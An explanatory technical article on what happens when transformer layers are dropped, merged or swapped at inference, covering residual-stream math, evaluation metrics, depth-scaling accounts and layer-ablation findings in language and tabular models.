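# Dropping and merging transformer layers at inference, and what the failures show about internal representations

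## How transformer layers work and what it means to drop or merge them

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current large language models, is a stack of layers that share one design and differ only in their learned weights. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers with about 202 million weights each. Every layer takes in vectors of a fixed length and returns vectors of the same length, so an experimenter can drop layer 12 and pass layer 11's output straight to layer 13, run the layers in another order, or average the weights of two neighbouring layers to merge them into one. The altered model still produces a next word without retraining, but how good that word is depends heavily on which layers the experimenter changed and how. Engineers drop or merge layers to make models cheaper to run, and researchers make these changes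 to work out what individual layers contribute.

### Hidden states and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each one, called its embedding. From then on, the model holds one vector per token at every depth, called the token's hidden state. Each layer, or block, changes the hidden state in two steps, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes in full.

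A layer's first step is attention, the only step that moves information from one token to another. The layer computes a query vector for the current token, and a key vector and a value vector for that token and every earlier one. The closer the match between the query and a token's key, the more of that token's value vector goes into the result. The second step is a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which processes each token separately with a matrix multiplication, a nonlinear function, and another matrix multiplication. While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it does not have to recompute them. This complicates using different layers for different tokens, because if a token skips a layer, the cache has no entry for it at that layer for later tokens to use.

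Current models normalise the hidden state before each step, dividing it by a measure of its size to keep the numbers in a workable range. Older designs normalised it after each step. *Accelerating Training of Transformer-Based Language Models with Progressive Layer Dropping* (2020) describes a test that switched off a random half of the layers during training. Performance fell significantly with normalisation after each step, but only modestly with normalisation before it.

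The layer does not overwrite the hidden state. It adds to it:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + g_l(h_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the hidden state that enters layer $l$, and $g_l(h_l)$ is the layer's update, the sum of its attention and MLP outputs. The update also depends on the hidden states of earlier tokens through attention, which the formula omits for brevity. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel between layers. The stream does no processing itself, and what a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

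Applying the formula from the first layer to the last, as Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, do, gives the final state of a model with $L$ layers as the embedding $h_1$ plus every update:

$$h_{L+1} = h_1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} g_l(h_l)$$

The model normalises this final state and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for each vocabulary token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

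Removing a layer subtracts its term from the sum and also changes the terms that later layers add. In a three-layer model without its second layer, the final state is $h_1 + g_1(h_1) + g_3(h_1 + g_1(h_1))$. The second update is missing, and the third layer computes its update from an input that it never received in training. In a deep model, this change in input affects every layer above the gap. Much of the research on dropping layers is about how large this effect is.

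### Dropping, merging and swapping on one example

Glavas, Chataoui and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic layer selection in decoder-only transformers*, write layer skipping with an on/off variable for each layer. In the notation used above:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + z_l \, g_l(h_l), \qquad z_l \in \{0, 1\}$$

When every $z_l$ is 1, this is the original model. Setting $z_l$ to 0 drops layer $l$, which researchers also call skipping, deleting or ablating it. The amount of computation, measured in layers, is the number of $z_l$ equal to 1.

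The layer-deletion test predates large language models. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), Veit, Wilber and Belongie deleted single blocks from trained image classifiers with the same additive structure as transformers, and accuracy hardly fell. Deleting any layer of VGG, a conventional network without that structure, reduced accuracy to chance. In *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (2019), Fan, Grave and Joulin trained transformers to tolerate dropped layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the deletion test on a transformer without such training.

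An eight-layer model is enough to show how the main interventions differ.

| Intervention | Layers that run, in order | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 | Original model |
| Uniform dropping | 1 2 4 6 8 | Layers 3, 5 and 7 off, at even intervals |
| Random dropping | 1 4 5 7 8 | Layers 2, 3 and 6 off, by a chance draw |
| Block dropping | 1 2 3 7 8 | Layers 4 to 6 off, one contiguous run |
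| Merging | 1 2 3 M 7 8 | M is a single layer built from the weights of 4, 5 and 6 |
| Replacement | 1 2 3 4 4 6 7 8 | A copy of layer 4 sits in position 5 |
| Interchange | 1 2 3 5 4 6 7 8 | Layers 4 and 5 trade positions |

Schemes that drop alternating layers differ in which layers they remove. Fan and colleagues drop every other layer across the whole depth of the model. The "alternate" dropping of Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models*, starts from the top, so dropping four layers out of twelve removes layers 5, 7, 9 and 11 and leaves the bottom layers untouched. The two schemes are not equivalent tests, because the bottom layers turn out to matter most.

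Random dropping can use one fixed draw of layers or a new draw for every batch of inputs. Glavas and colleagues redraw for every batch and always keep the first layer, so their score is an average over many shortened models. The score from a single fixed draw may depend on luck. Studies of block dropping differ in where they place the block. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, centre it in the middle of the model. Gromov and colleagues put it wherever the hidden state changes direction least between the block's start and end. Early exit, which stops at some layer and predicts from there, amounts to dropping a block that includes the last layer.

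In the simplest form of merging, each weight of M is the average of the corresponding weights in layers 4, 5 and 6. Merging needs the most care because it removes those layers' three updates, as dropping does, and also adds a new update from weights that no training run produced. Replacement also adds an update in the wrong place, but the copied layer's weights worked in their original position.

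Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, argues that replacement and interchange test different properties, and that researchers often conflate them when they ask whether two layers are "equivalent". Replacement tests whether one layer can substitute for another, while interchange keeps both computations and tests whether their order matters. A pair of layers can pass one test and fail the other.

### Measuring the damage

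Perplexity is the most common measure. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave 20 tokens equal probability at every step, with the right one always among them, would score 20. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured a perplexity of 13.7 for the intact Llama 3.1 8B on a set of Wikipedia text. They tried every way of removing twelve of its 32 layers in adjacent pairs, and the least harmful raised perplexity to 84.2.

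KL divergence needs no correct answer. It compares the original model's next-token probabilities $p$ with the altered model's $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two models' predictions agree exactly. A coarser measure is top-1 agreement, the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) report both in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. A change in either measure does not always mean the model got worse. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, found a layer of the Mistral model whose removal raised accuracy on one mathematics dataset by about 25%. Averages can also hide bad cases. For the pair of layers in GPT-2 Medium that looked most interchangeable, Garcia measured a mean replacement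 KL of 0.036, but the worst value was about seven times that.

Other measures ignore the output and compare hidden states. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\| \, \|y\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, whatever their lengths. Block Influence (BI) is one minus the cosine similarity between a layer's input and its output, averaged over tokens, so a layer that barely changes the direction of the hidden state scores near zero. BI takes little compute, since one pass over the data scores every layer, and many pruning methods rely on it or a close variant.

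An importance score based on cosine similarity is also a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses when a layer is removed. Hinostroza and colleagues prove that a transformer can exist in which removing the lowest-scoring layer takes accuracy from perfect to zero, even when that layer's score is arbitrarily close to zero. This can happen because later layers amplify the small change that the layer makes. Real models are less extreme, but across three of them and ten datasets, the correlation between cosine similarity and the actual loss of accuracy was moderate at best (−0.46 in Pythia) and very weak at worst (−0.15 in OLMo).

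Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced, compares whole sets of hidden states. Let the rows of $X$ be the states of $n$ inputs at one layer and the rows of $Y$ their states at another. The matrices $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ then hold the inner product of every pair of inputs. After centring both, which removes the effect of the average state and gives $\bar K$ and $\bar L$, the score is

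$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle \bar K, \bar L \rangle}{\|\bar K\| \, \|\bar L\|}$$

CKA runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that both layers arrange the inputs in the same pattern. It captures only that pattern, so if one layer's states were a rotated copy of another's, CKA would be 1 even though a later layer could not use the rotated version. Garcia's results for Qwen3-8B show the practical effect of this limitation. Removing the layer chosen using CKA raised perplexity by 9.6%, compared with 2.5% for the layer chosen using interchange.

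Benchmarks test abilities more directly, and their format matters as much as their topic. HellaSwag describes an everyday situation and offers four continuations, only one of them sensible. The tester checks which option the model gives the highest probability, so the model doesn't have to write anything, and guessing scores 25%. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, which is close to ordinary next-token prediction. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems. One asks how many clips a girl sold altogether if she sold them to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reports that the standard solutions take two to eight calculations, and it counts an answer as correct only if it matches exactly. The model has to write out the solution,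 with each token building on the ones before, so one error can ruin the rest, and guessing scores close to zero.

Multiple-choice scores can also mislead. Su and colleagues report BoolQ, a yes/no reading test, separately from their other tasks because removing layers shifts a model's general tendency to answer "yes" or "no". This shift can change the BoolQ score by 20 points or more with no matching change elsewhere.

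### Frozen and healed models

People drop layers to speed up inference, to compress a model, or to learn what a trained model's layers do, and a result obtained for one aim can mislead when applied to another. To speed up inference, a system keeps the full model available and chooses which layers to run for each input. Glavas and colleagues estimated the possible gain on a 24-layer model with an idealised controller that chose the best of four layer budgets for every prompt. It matched the full model's score with 5.6 layers on average, but it relied on knowing the scores in advance, which no real controller could do. Compression removes layers permanently. *SimDiff* (2026) reports a speed-up of up to 1.49 times after pruning 12 layers from Llama 3.1 8B.

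It makes sense to repair a shortened model if the goal is compression. Gromov and colleagues call this healing, and they did it by briefly fine-tuning the model on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. But healing is a serious problem for learning what layers do, because it changes the model being studied. The remaining layers have new weights, and some of them may have taken over work that the missing layers used to do.

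There is strong evidence that training a model after removing layers can make its scores a poor guide to the layers' importance. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of a model's layers by several methods and then fine-tuned each version. The scores were nearly the same whichever layers were removed, and even random removal was competitive. The same researchers' tests without fine-tuning showed that the layers differ more than these scores suggest. When half the layers were removed, the scores diverged again, with the best method at 42.2 out of 100 and random removal at 20.5. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), a Mistral model missing seven layers kept 0.236 of its original GSM8K score after fine-tuning on a standard dataset, 0.395 after fine-tuning on data it had generated itself, and 0.61 when reinforcement learning followed. Those differences come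 from the recovery training, so they don't measure what the lost layers did.

Even a repair that needs no training can change which layers are best to drop. Su and colleagues scored about 53,000 pruned versions of four models, with and without a linear map fitted to replace each missing run of layers. Without the map, when eight or more layers were removed, the best choice always split them into separate runs, and the best single block had a perplexity 18% to 588% higher than that choice. With the map, the best choice was one block, or one block and a second run.

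Studies of what layers do therefore keep the weights frozen, as Sun and colleagues did in all their Llama 2 experiments. Their main BERT results are an exception because the standard BERT evaluation includes fine-tuning. A model's earlier training can also affect how well it tolerates losing layers. *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) reports that stopping one layer early significantly worsens an ordinary model's predictions, while a model pretrained with layers randomly switched off can lose several from the top with little change.

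## What the structure of residual networks predicts about removing a layer

With the weights frozen, the residual formula gives the exact cost of a deletion. Take two neighbouring layers with updates $g_1$ and $g_2$, and let $x$ be the hidden state that enters the first. The intact pair outputs $x + g_1(x) + g_2(x + g_1(x))$. Without the first layer, the output is $x + g_2(x)$. The difference is

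$$g_1(x) + \big[\,g_2(x + g_1(x)) - g_2(x)\,\big]$$

The first term is the lost update. The bracket, called the cross term below, is the change in the next layer's update. It is zero only when that layer computes the same update with or without the layer before it. Kim and Lim (2026) study the cross term in *Functional Depth Is Learned*.

Interchange outputs $x + g_2(x) + g_1(x + g_2(x))$. Both versions contain $g_1(x)$ and $g_2(x)$, so these cancel in the subtraction and only cross terms remain:

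$$\big[\,g_2(x + g_1(x)) - g_2(x)\,\big] - \big[\,g_1(x + g_2(x)) - g_1(x)\,\big]$$

If both updates are small, this difference is even smaller. *I Dropped a Neural Net* (2026), which recovers the correct sequence of 48 residual blocks, estimates the difference to be on the order of $\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|$. Merging has no such cancellation, because the averaged layer's update is neither $g_1$ nor $g_2$.

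Two examples, with single numbers in place of vectors, show how much the effect of removing a layer can vary. Both start from $x = 1$. In the first, each layer adds a tenth of its input. In the second, layer 1 adds a tenth of its input, and layer 2 adds 0.5 only if its input exceeds 1.05.

| | Both layers add 0.1x | Layer 2 has a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1.21 | 1.6 |
| Layer 1 deleted | 1.10 | 1.0 |
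| Layer 2 deleted | 1.10 | 1.1 |
| Both deleted | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Layers swapped | 1.21 | 1.1 |

In the first case, deleting layer 1 changes the output by 0.11, of which 0.10 is the layer's own update and 0.01 is the cross term. Swapping the two layers changes nothing. In the second case, layer 1 still adds only 0.1, but deleting it changes the output by 0.6, because layer 2 then receives an input of 1.0, which is below its threshold. A score based on the size of layer 1's own update would miss five sixths of that change. Swapping the layers changes the output by 0.5, because layer 2 runs first and again receives 1.0.

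### Three accounts of depth

A trained model could resemble either case, depending on how it uses its depth. In the ensemble account, from Veit and colleagues, a signal can pass through each block or around it, so a network of $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths from input to output, and deleting one block removes half of them. Deletion removes a larger share of the long paths than of the short ones. By their formula, deleting 10 of 54 blocks leaves about 34% of the paths that run through five blocks, but only about 0.04% of those that run through 27. In their image classifier, nearly all of the training signal came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, so many of the paths that mattered would survive. Error rose smoothly as they deleted or reordered more blocks, which the account predicts.

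The path count describes the output exactly only if the blocks are linear. A nonlinear $g_2(x + g_1(x))$ does not split into one part for $x$ and another for $g_1(x)$. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, also object that the ensemble account does not explain how a block can work properly when its input changes. They propose that an early block makes a rough estimate of a set of features, and later blocks gradually refine it without changing what each feature represents. Removing a block then leaves the next one with a slightly worse estimate of the same features. In a 50-layer image classifier, the average difference between the intermediate and final estimates was close to zero in three of four stages, and the spread of the differences shrank from block to block. The fourth stage fit this pattern less well.

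Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, give refinement a mathematical form. For small updates, the final loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(h_{L+1}) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{l=i}^{L} g_l(h_l) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_l)}{\partial h_l}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(h_l)$ is the loss if the model predicted directly from $h_l$. Training lowers the sum by making each update point against the gradient, so each layer acts roughly like one step of gradient descent on the hidden state. In the image classifiers tested, the updates pointed against the gradient on average, most clearly in the higher blocks. But in two of the four designs, the first blocks changed the state by up to twice its own length, and deleting them was catastrophic.

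The third account, step-by-step composition, is the traditional view of deep learning. Each layer builds a new representation from the previous one, for example shapes from edges and then objects from shapes.

| Account | What a layer does | Deleting one layer | Swapping neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Adds one of many loosely dependent contributions | Small loss | Small loss |
| Refinement | Improves an existing estimate | Small loss, except where the estimate first forms | Small loss among refining layers |
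| Composition | Builds a new representation from the last one | Collapse | Collapse |

Deletion tests can therefore count against composition, but they are poor at telling an ensemble from refinement.

### The case for ensemble averaging

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, distinguish the two by how fast loss falls as models get deeper. Suppose each of $\ell$ layers approximates the whole transformation, contributes $1/\ell$ of it, and makes an independent error. The errors partly cancel, so the total error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. Near its minimum, loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss that depends on depth falls as $1/\ell$.

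Under smooth refinement, the $\ell$ layers are steps along a smooth curve, and each step has an error of about $1/\ell^2$. If these errors are independent, they add up to about $1/\ell^{3/2}$, and squaring that gives a loss of about $1/\ell^3$. Doubling the depth should therefore cut this part of the loss to an eighth, compared with a half under averaging.

Liu and colleagues fitted about 200 results from Chinchilla, a family of language models that DeepMind trained to study scaling, and found an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3. They also trained small residual networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer teacher network. When the teacher's layers had independent weights, the exponent was close to 1. When all its layers shared the same weights, which makes its hidden states follow a smooth curve, the exponent reached 3, but only after long training. Earlier, it was also near 1, so an exponent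 near 1 does not by itself rule out a smooth model that has not finished training.

In Pythia-410M, a small open model, the hidden states of 99.6% of tokens changed direction by similar small angles throughout the middle layers. If the layers worked by composition, simple inputs should finish early, but only 0.4% of tokens stopped changing, and the ones the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents. Across Pythia models of different depths, the average angle in the middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to depth. Successive updates also pointed in nearly unrelated directions, whereas steps along a smooth curve would point in similar ones.

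This is good evidence about the average behaviour of middle layers but much weaker evidence about any particular layer. The first and last layers turned the state by almost a right angle and don't fit the averaging explanation. Liu and colleagues also accept that another mechanism could produce the same exponent, and that layers may form groups that have different functions, with averaging inside each group. They found two such groups in Pythia-12B on the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". If models are built this way, removing some layers from every group should do less harm than removing one group entirely.

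Kim and Lim's results limit how independent the layers can be. They measured the cross term for adjacent layers as a multiple of the later layer's full update. In Pythia-410M it averaged 0.35 at initialisation and 0.62 at the last checkpoint they tested. They extended the measure to longer runs of layers by adding and subtracting the outputs of every subset, which isolates the part that depends on all the layers in the run together. For six adjacent layers, this joint part rose from 0.02 to 0.98. It can exceed 1, so it is not a share of the update. The joint part matters to the output, since subtracting it raised perplexity more than subtracting a random vector of equal length in seven models and at every run length from two to six.

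So the layers in the same model make small, even updates and also depend heavily on their neighbours. These findings are compatible because a cross term 0.62 times the size of a small update is still small next to the whole hidden state. But the dependence between layers rules out the simplest version of the ensemble account, in which each layer adds much the same thing whatever came before it.

### The curse of depth

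None of the three accounts explains why late layers in particular should be easy to remove. One explanation is that normalising before each step leaves the stream itself unnormalised, so it can grow as updates accumulate. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) argues that if every update has length 1 and the directions are independent, the sum of $L$ updates has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$. The next update is then half as long as the stream after four updates, and a tenth as long after a hundred. Later layers must produce longer updates to have the same effect, and trained models do this to some extent.

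Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, named the resulting weakness of late layers. They prove that if states and weights are independent and Gaussian, the variance of the hidden state, $\sigma^2$, grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. Normalisation divides the state by roughly $\sigma$, so when the state is large, a change of fixed size barely affects what the layer computes. Deleting a late layer therefore does less damage as the stream grows, both because the layer's update is small relative to the stream and because the layers after it respond less to its absence. If the growth is exponential, very deep layers pass their input through almost unchanged.

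The best evidence that normalisation is responsible comes from two 130-million-parameter models that Sun, Song and colleagues trained from scratch, differing only in where they normalised. The late layers were the most alike and the easiest to remove when normalisation came before each step, whereas the early layers were when it came after.

Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, compared models that differed only in depth. They replaced each layer with the linear map that best fitted its inputs and outputs, and counted the layer as useful if this raised the loss by more than 10%. The share of useful layers fell from 0.75 in the 12-layer model to 0.53 in the 32-layer model, and the extra 20 layers improved perplexity only from 13.72 to 13.47. *LayerRoPE* (2026) found that models with normalisation before each step stopped improving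 after 256 layers and got worse at 512, although the 512-layer result comes from a single training run.

But growth in the stream is probably only part of the cause. Sun, Song and colleagues proposed slowing the growth with LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) tested this at 1.7 billion parameters, and the model relied on its late layers even less than the baseline did. Late layers did contribute more to the final prediction when training began with a shallow model and inserted copies of its middle layers along the way. The way a model is trained therefore affects how much its late layers matter, independently of any control of the stream's size.

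Even a small update can be costly to lose, though, if later layers amplify the change.

### How later layers pass on an error

The Jacobian of a layer's update, $J_l$, is the matrix of its derivatives. It gives the change in the update for a small change in the input. If a deletion leaves an error $e$ in the hidden state, the next layer carries that error forward and adds its own response, so the error becomes $e + J_l e$. After the layers from $a$ to $b$ it is approximately

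$$(I + J_b) \cdots (I + J_{a+1})(I + J_a)\, e$$

In the scalar case, an error of 0.1 grows to 0.34 after three layers with $J = 0.5$ and shrinks to 0.0125 after three layers with $J = -0.5$.

Garcia estimated the norm of $J_l$ for two 24-layer models. This norm is the largest factor by which a layer's update can stretch a small change in its input. In GPT-2 Medium it fell from about 18 at the first layer to 0.75 at layer 20, counting from zero. In Pythia-410M it was about 1 at layer 12 and rose to 12.3 at the last layer. Garcia concludes that errors shrink in the deep layers of GPT-2 and grow in those of Pythia, which would help explain why replacing layers does more harm in some models than in others.

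The conclusion about GPT-2 is too strong. The error passes through $I + J_l$, not $J_l$ alone, so a norm of 0.75 allows it to grow by a factor of up to 1.75 or shrink to as little as a quarter of its size, depending on its direction. The Pythia norms are also upper limits. They show that strong amplification is possible, but a typical error may not lie in the direction amplified most.

The argument about interchange holds up better. For small updates, swapping layers $i$ and $i+1$ changes the state by about

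$$J_i\, g_{i+1} - J_{i+1}\, g_i$$

while replacing one with the other changes it by about $g_i - g_{i+1}$. Garcia points out that the swap cost can be small for several reasons. The Jacobians may be small, the two layers may compute nearly the same function, or two quite different layers may have cross terms that happen to cancel. In the last case the layers tolerate a swap but cannot stand in for each other. Running both on the same input is different again. As *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (2026) shows for the attention and MLP steps, that removes a single cross term, with no second one to cancel it.

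All of this assumes small errors, but deleting a layer may cause a large one. In the threshold example, layer 2's derivative is zero at both 1.0 and 1.1, so the Jacobian predicts no cross term, but the actual cross term is 0.5. Measurements on Llama 2 7B suggest that error growth only partly predicts the effect of removing a layer. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) measured the factor by which each layer enlarged an error relative to the hidden state. The distance of that factor from 1 had a correlation of 0.46 with how much removing the layer degraded the model.

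### Why the costs of several deletions do not add up

If $C$ is the cross term of two layers, deleting the first changes the output by $g_1(x) + C$, deleting the second by $g_2(x) + C$, and deleting both by $g_1(x) + g_2(x) + C$. Adding the two individual changes counts $C$ twice. In the threshold example, deleting the first layer alone changes the output by 0.6 and deleting the second alone by 0.5, but deleting both changes it by only 0.6, because deleting the first already disables the second.

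Single-layer tests can also underestimate the effect of removing several layers together. Suppose layer 1 adds 0.5, and layer 2 adds 0.5 only if its input is below 1.2. Starting from 1, the pair outputs 1.5. Removing either layer alone leaves the output unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 0.5. Real models contain backups of this kind. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) switched off eleven attention heads in GPT-2 small that help it pick the right name to complete a sentence. The model's margin in favour of that name fell by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 predicted from single-head tests.

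Even if the errors in the hidden state simply added, the damage to the predictions would not. Su and colleagues show that for a small error $\delta$ in the state, the KL divergence is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\, \delta$$

where the matrix $F$ measures how strongly the predictions respond to each direction. Doubling $\delta$ quadruples the divergence, so two deletions that push the state the same way do more than twice the harm of one.

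They removed layers in pairs from four models and found both kinds of departure. For most of the network, removing two nearby pairs did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. This excess shrank as the pairs got farther apart and was close to zero beyond about ten layers. It persisted when they put each removed layer's average update back in, so the loss of a constant shift does not explain it. The exceptions were a few critical pairs, usually the first ones, each of which more than doubled perplexity when removed alone. Removing two of these did far less damage than the sum, because the first removal had already broken the model.

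Ranking layers by the damage from removing each one alone can be a very poor guide to removing more than one. Garcia ranked the layers of Qwen3-8B by a first-order estimate of importance, which gave several very early layers the lowest scores. Removing just two of the layers selected by this ranking raised perplexity by 422%.

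## Deleting or swapping one layer at a time

Deleting a single layer avoids interactions between deletions, so it shows more clearly at which depths losing a layer hurts a model most. Lad and colleagues did this in 16 models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5), with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12 to 48 layers. They tested the models on a million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection.

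At each depth, Lad and colleagues compared deleting a layer with swapping two neighbours. If the original order is 1-2-3-4-5, the swap runs 1-2-4-3-5 and the matching deletion runs 1-2-4-5. Layer 4 receives layer 2's output in both cases, so the only difference is that the swap still runs layer 3, one step late. In the middle of the models, swapping caused less damage than deleting, so the delayed layer still helped. They take this as a sign that some layers' operations work in either order, but small updates alone could produce the same result, as the residual formula shows.

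### Fragile ends and a tolerant middle

Lad and colleagues report that models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 predictions when one layer was deleted or swapped. This range cannot include the first layer, because deleting or swapping it ruined every model's predictions. Even at 95% agreement, one next token in 20 changes, so tasks that need a long exact answer, such as arithmetic and code, can suffer more than one would expect from the average.

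The way the models failed without their first layer is informative. They could have produced the same token every time, but their predictions had very high entropy instead. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability:

$$H = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$$

Entropy is zero when the model gives all the probability to one token. If GPT-2 gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, the entropy would be 15.6 bits. So without the first layer, the models' predictions are closer to uniform guesses than to confident errors. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer extends the embedding, converting token vectors into the form that all later layers use.

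Results for the last layers vary more across models. In some models, swapping the last two layers was about as destructive as changing the first, but the GPT-2 models kept most of their predictions. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports an earlier deletion test in which only the first layer was crucial, and removing any other layer barely raised perplexity.

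Sun and colleagues ran the same kind of sweep on Llama 2 7B and scored it on LAMBADA. They skipped each layer in turn, then switched each with its neighbour. The model was fairly robust to both changes except, again, at the first and last few layers. Layer 6, for example, could use layer 4's output even though it had only received layer 5's in training. They conclude that the middle layers share a representation space, meaning that each can use the others' output. This doesn't imply that the layers do the same job, and replacing the other middle layers with copies of the centre layer did far more damage than skipping them.

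### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues propose that language models work in four stages, in this order:

| Stage | What the layers would do |
|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine the pieces of words and names into whole units |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of meaning from the context |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn those features into candidates for the next token |
| Residual sharpening | Remove leftover features and settle the final probabilities |

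The deletion results show a fragile start, a tolerant middle and, in most models, a sensitive end. They would not suggest four stages on their own, because the boundary between the second and third stages falls inside the tolerant middle. Evidence for that boundary has to come from other measurements.

The main evidence for detokenization comes from attention patterns. Lad and colleagues measured how much attention each token pays to the 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens before it, and found that early layers concentrate on close neighbours much more than later ones do. They also looked for attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step, that join the pieces of long words such as "shenanigans". In one such head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B, the last piece of a word attended most strongly to its first piece. The head did not show this pattern on tokens that did not form a word. This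 is good evidence that some, though not necessarily all, word assembly happens early.

The evidence for feature engineering comes from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's hidden states to predict a property of the input. If a probe succeeds, the states contain that property in an easily readable form. Lad and colleagues used pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "the river bank" and "the robbed bank", and trained probes to tell whether the word has the same meaning in both. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. The peak was modest, as accuracy ranged from about 0.52 to about 0.64 and guessing scores 0.5.

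To test whether the model was already using these features to predict, they applied the logit lens. This method takes the hidden state after layer $l$ and treats it as though it were the final one:

$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_{l+1})\big)$$

The matrix $W_U$ turns the model's final state into a score for each token, and applying it to intermediate states gives early predictions. The entropy of these predictions stayed high until about the middle of the model and then fell steadily, while the predictions moved closer to the final ones. Lad and colleagues conclude that features of meaning exist mid-model before they contribute to a confident prediction.

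But the logit lens can only decode information that is already in the last layer's format. A flat prediction at layer 10 could mean that the model has no good candidates yet, or that it represents them in a form that $W_U$ cannot decode. So the fall in entropy may partly reflect a change of format rather than new information.

Individual neurons provide some support for prediction ensembling. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by $W_U$ gives its direct effect on each token's logit. Prediction neurons strongly raise the logits of a small set of tokens, and suppression neurons strongly lower the logits of a small set. In all 16 models, prediction neurons began to appear around the midpoint and became more common in later layers, until suppression neurons outnumbered them near the end. Both kinds are rare, making up no more than about 3% of any layer's neurons in the GPT-2 models. Because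 the classification uses only the weights, it shows which tokens a neuron would promote or suppress when active, but not how much the model depends on that neuron.

The swaps add a different kind of evidence for a change at the midpoint. In Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, Lad and colleagues compared each MLP's output in its new position with its own usual output and its neighbour's. Before the midpoint, when an MLP was moved one place earlier, its output was closer to that of the MLP it had displaced than to its own usual output. After the midpoint, MLPs produced much the same output in either position, and it had little in common with their neighbours' output. The later MLPs therefore look more specialised, yet the model still tolerates losing most of the layers they belong to.

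The evidence for the last stage is the increase in suppression neurons, the growing size of the MLP outputs, and a test that ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating blocks from the later half lowered the entropy of the predictions, which means they became more confident but not necessarily better. Repeating layers at 80–90% of the depth also raised some benchmark scores. The final version of the study, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), renamed this stage "residual calibration" and called the whole scheme a hypothesis, where the earlier abstract had called it a framework. "Hypothesis" is a fair description because the stages are averages over many tokens, their boundaries are approximate, and more than one can take place in the same layer.

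### The same tests on tables

If the first layer is fragile because of how transformers process any input, the same fragility should appear in models that do not process language. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, tested this by skipping, repeating and swapping layers in six tabular foundation models on 49 small classification datasets. These transformers receive a table of labelled and unlabelled rows and predict the missing labels without any change to their weights.

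Early layers again mattered most, and skipping a middle or late layer did little or no harm. Unlike in language models, the last layer was not especially important. Swapping neighbouring layers also did considerably more harm than in language models. So a transformer can tolerate losing a layer and still depend on the order of the remaining layers.

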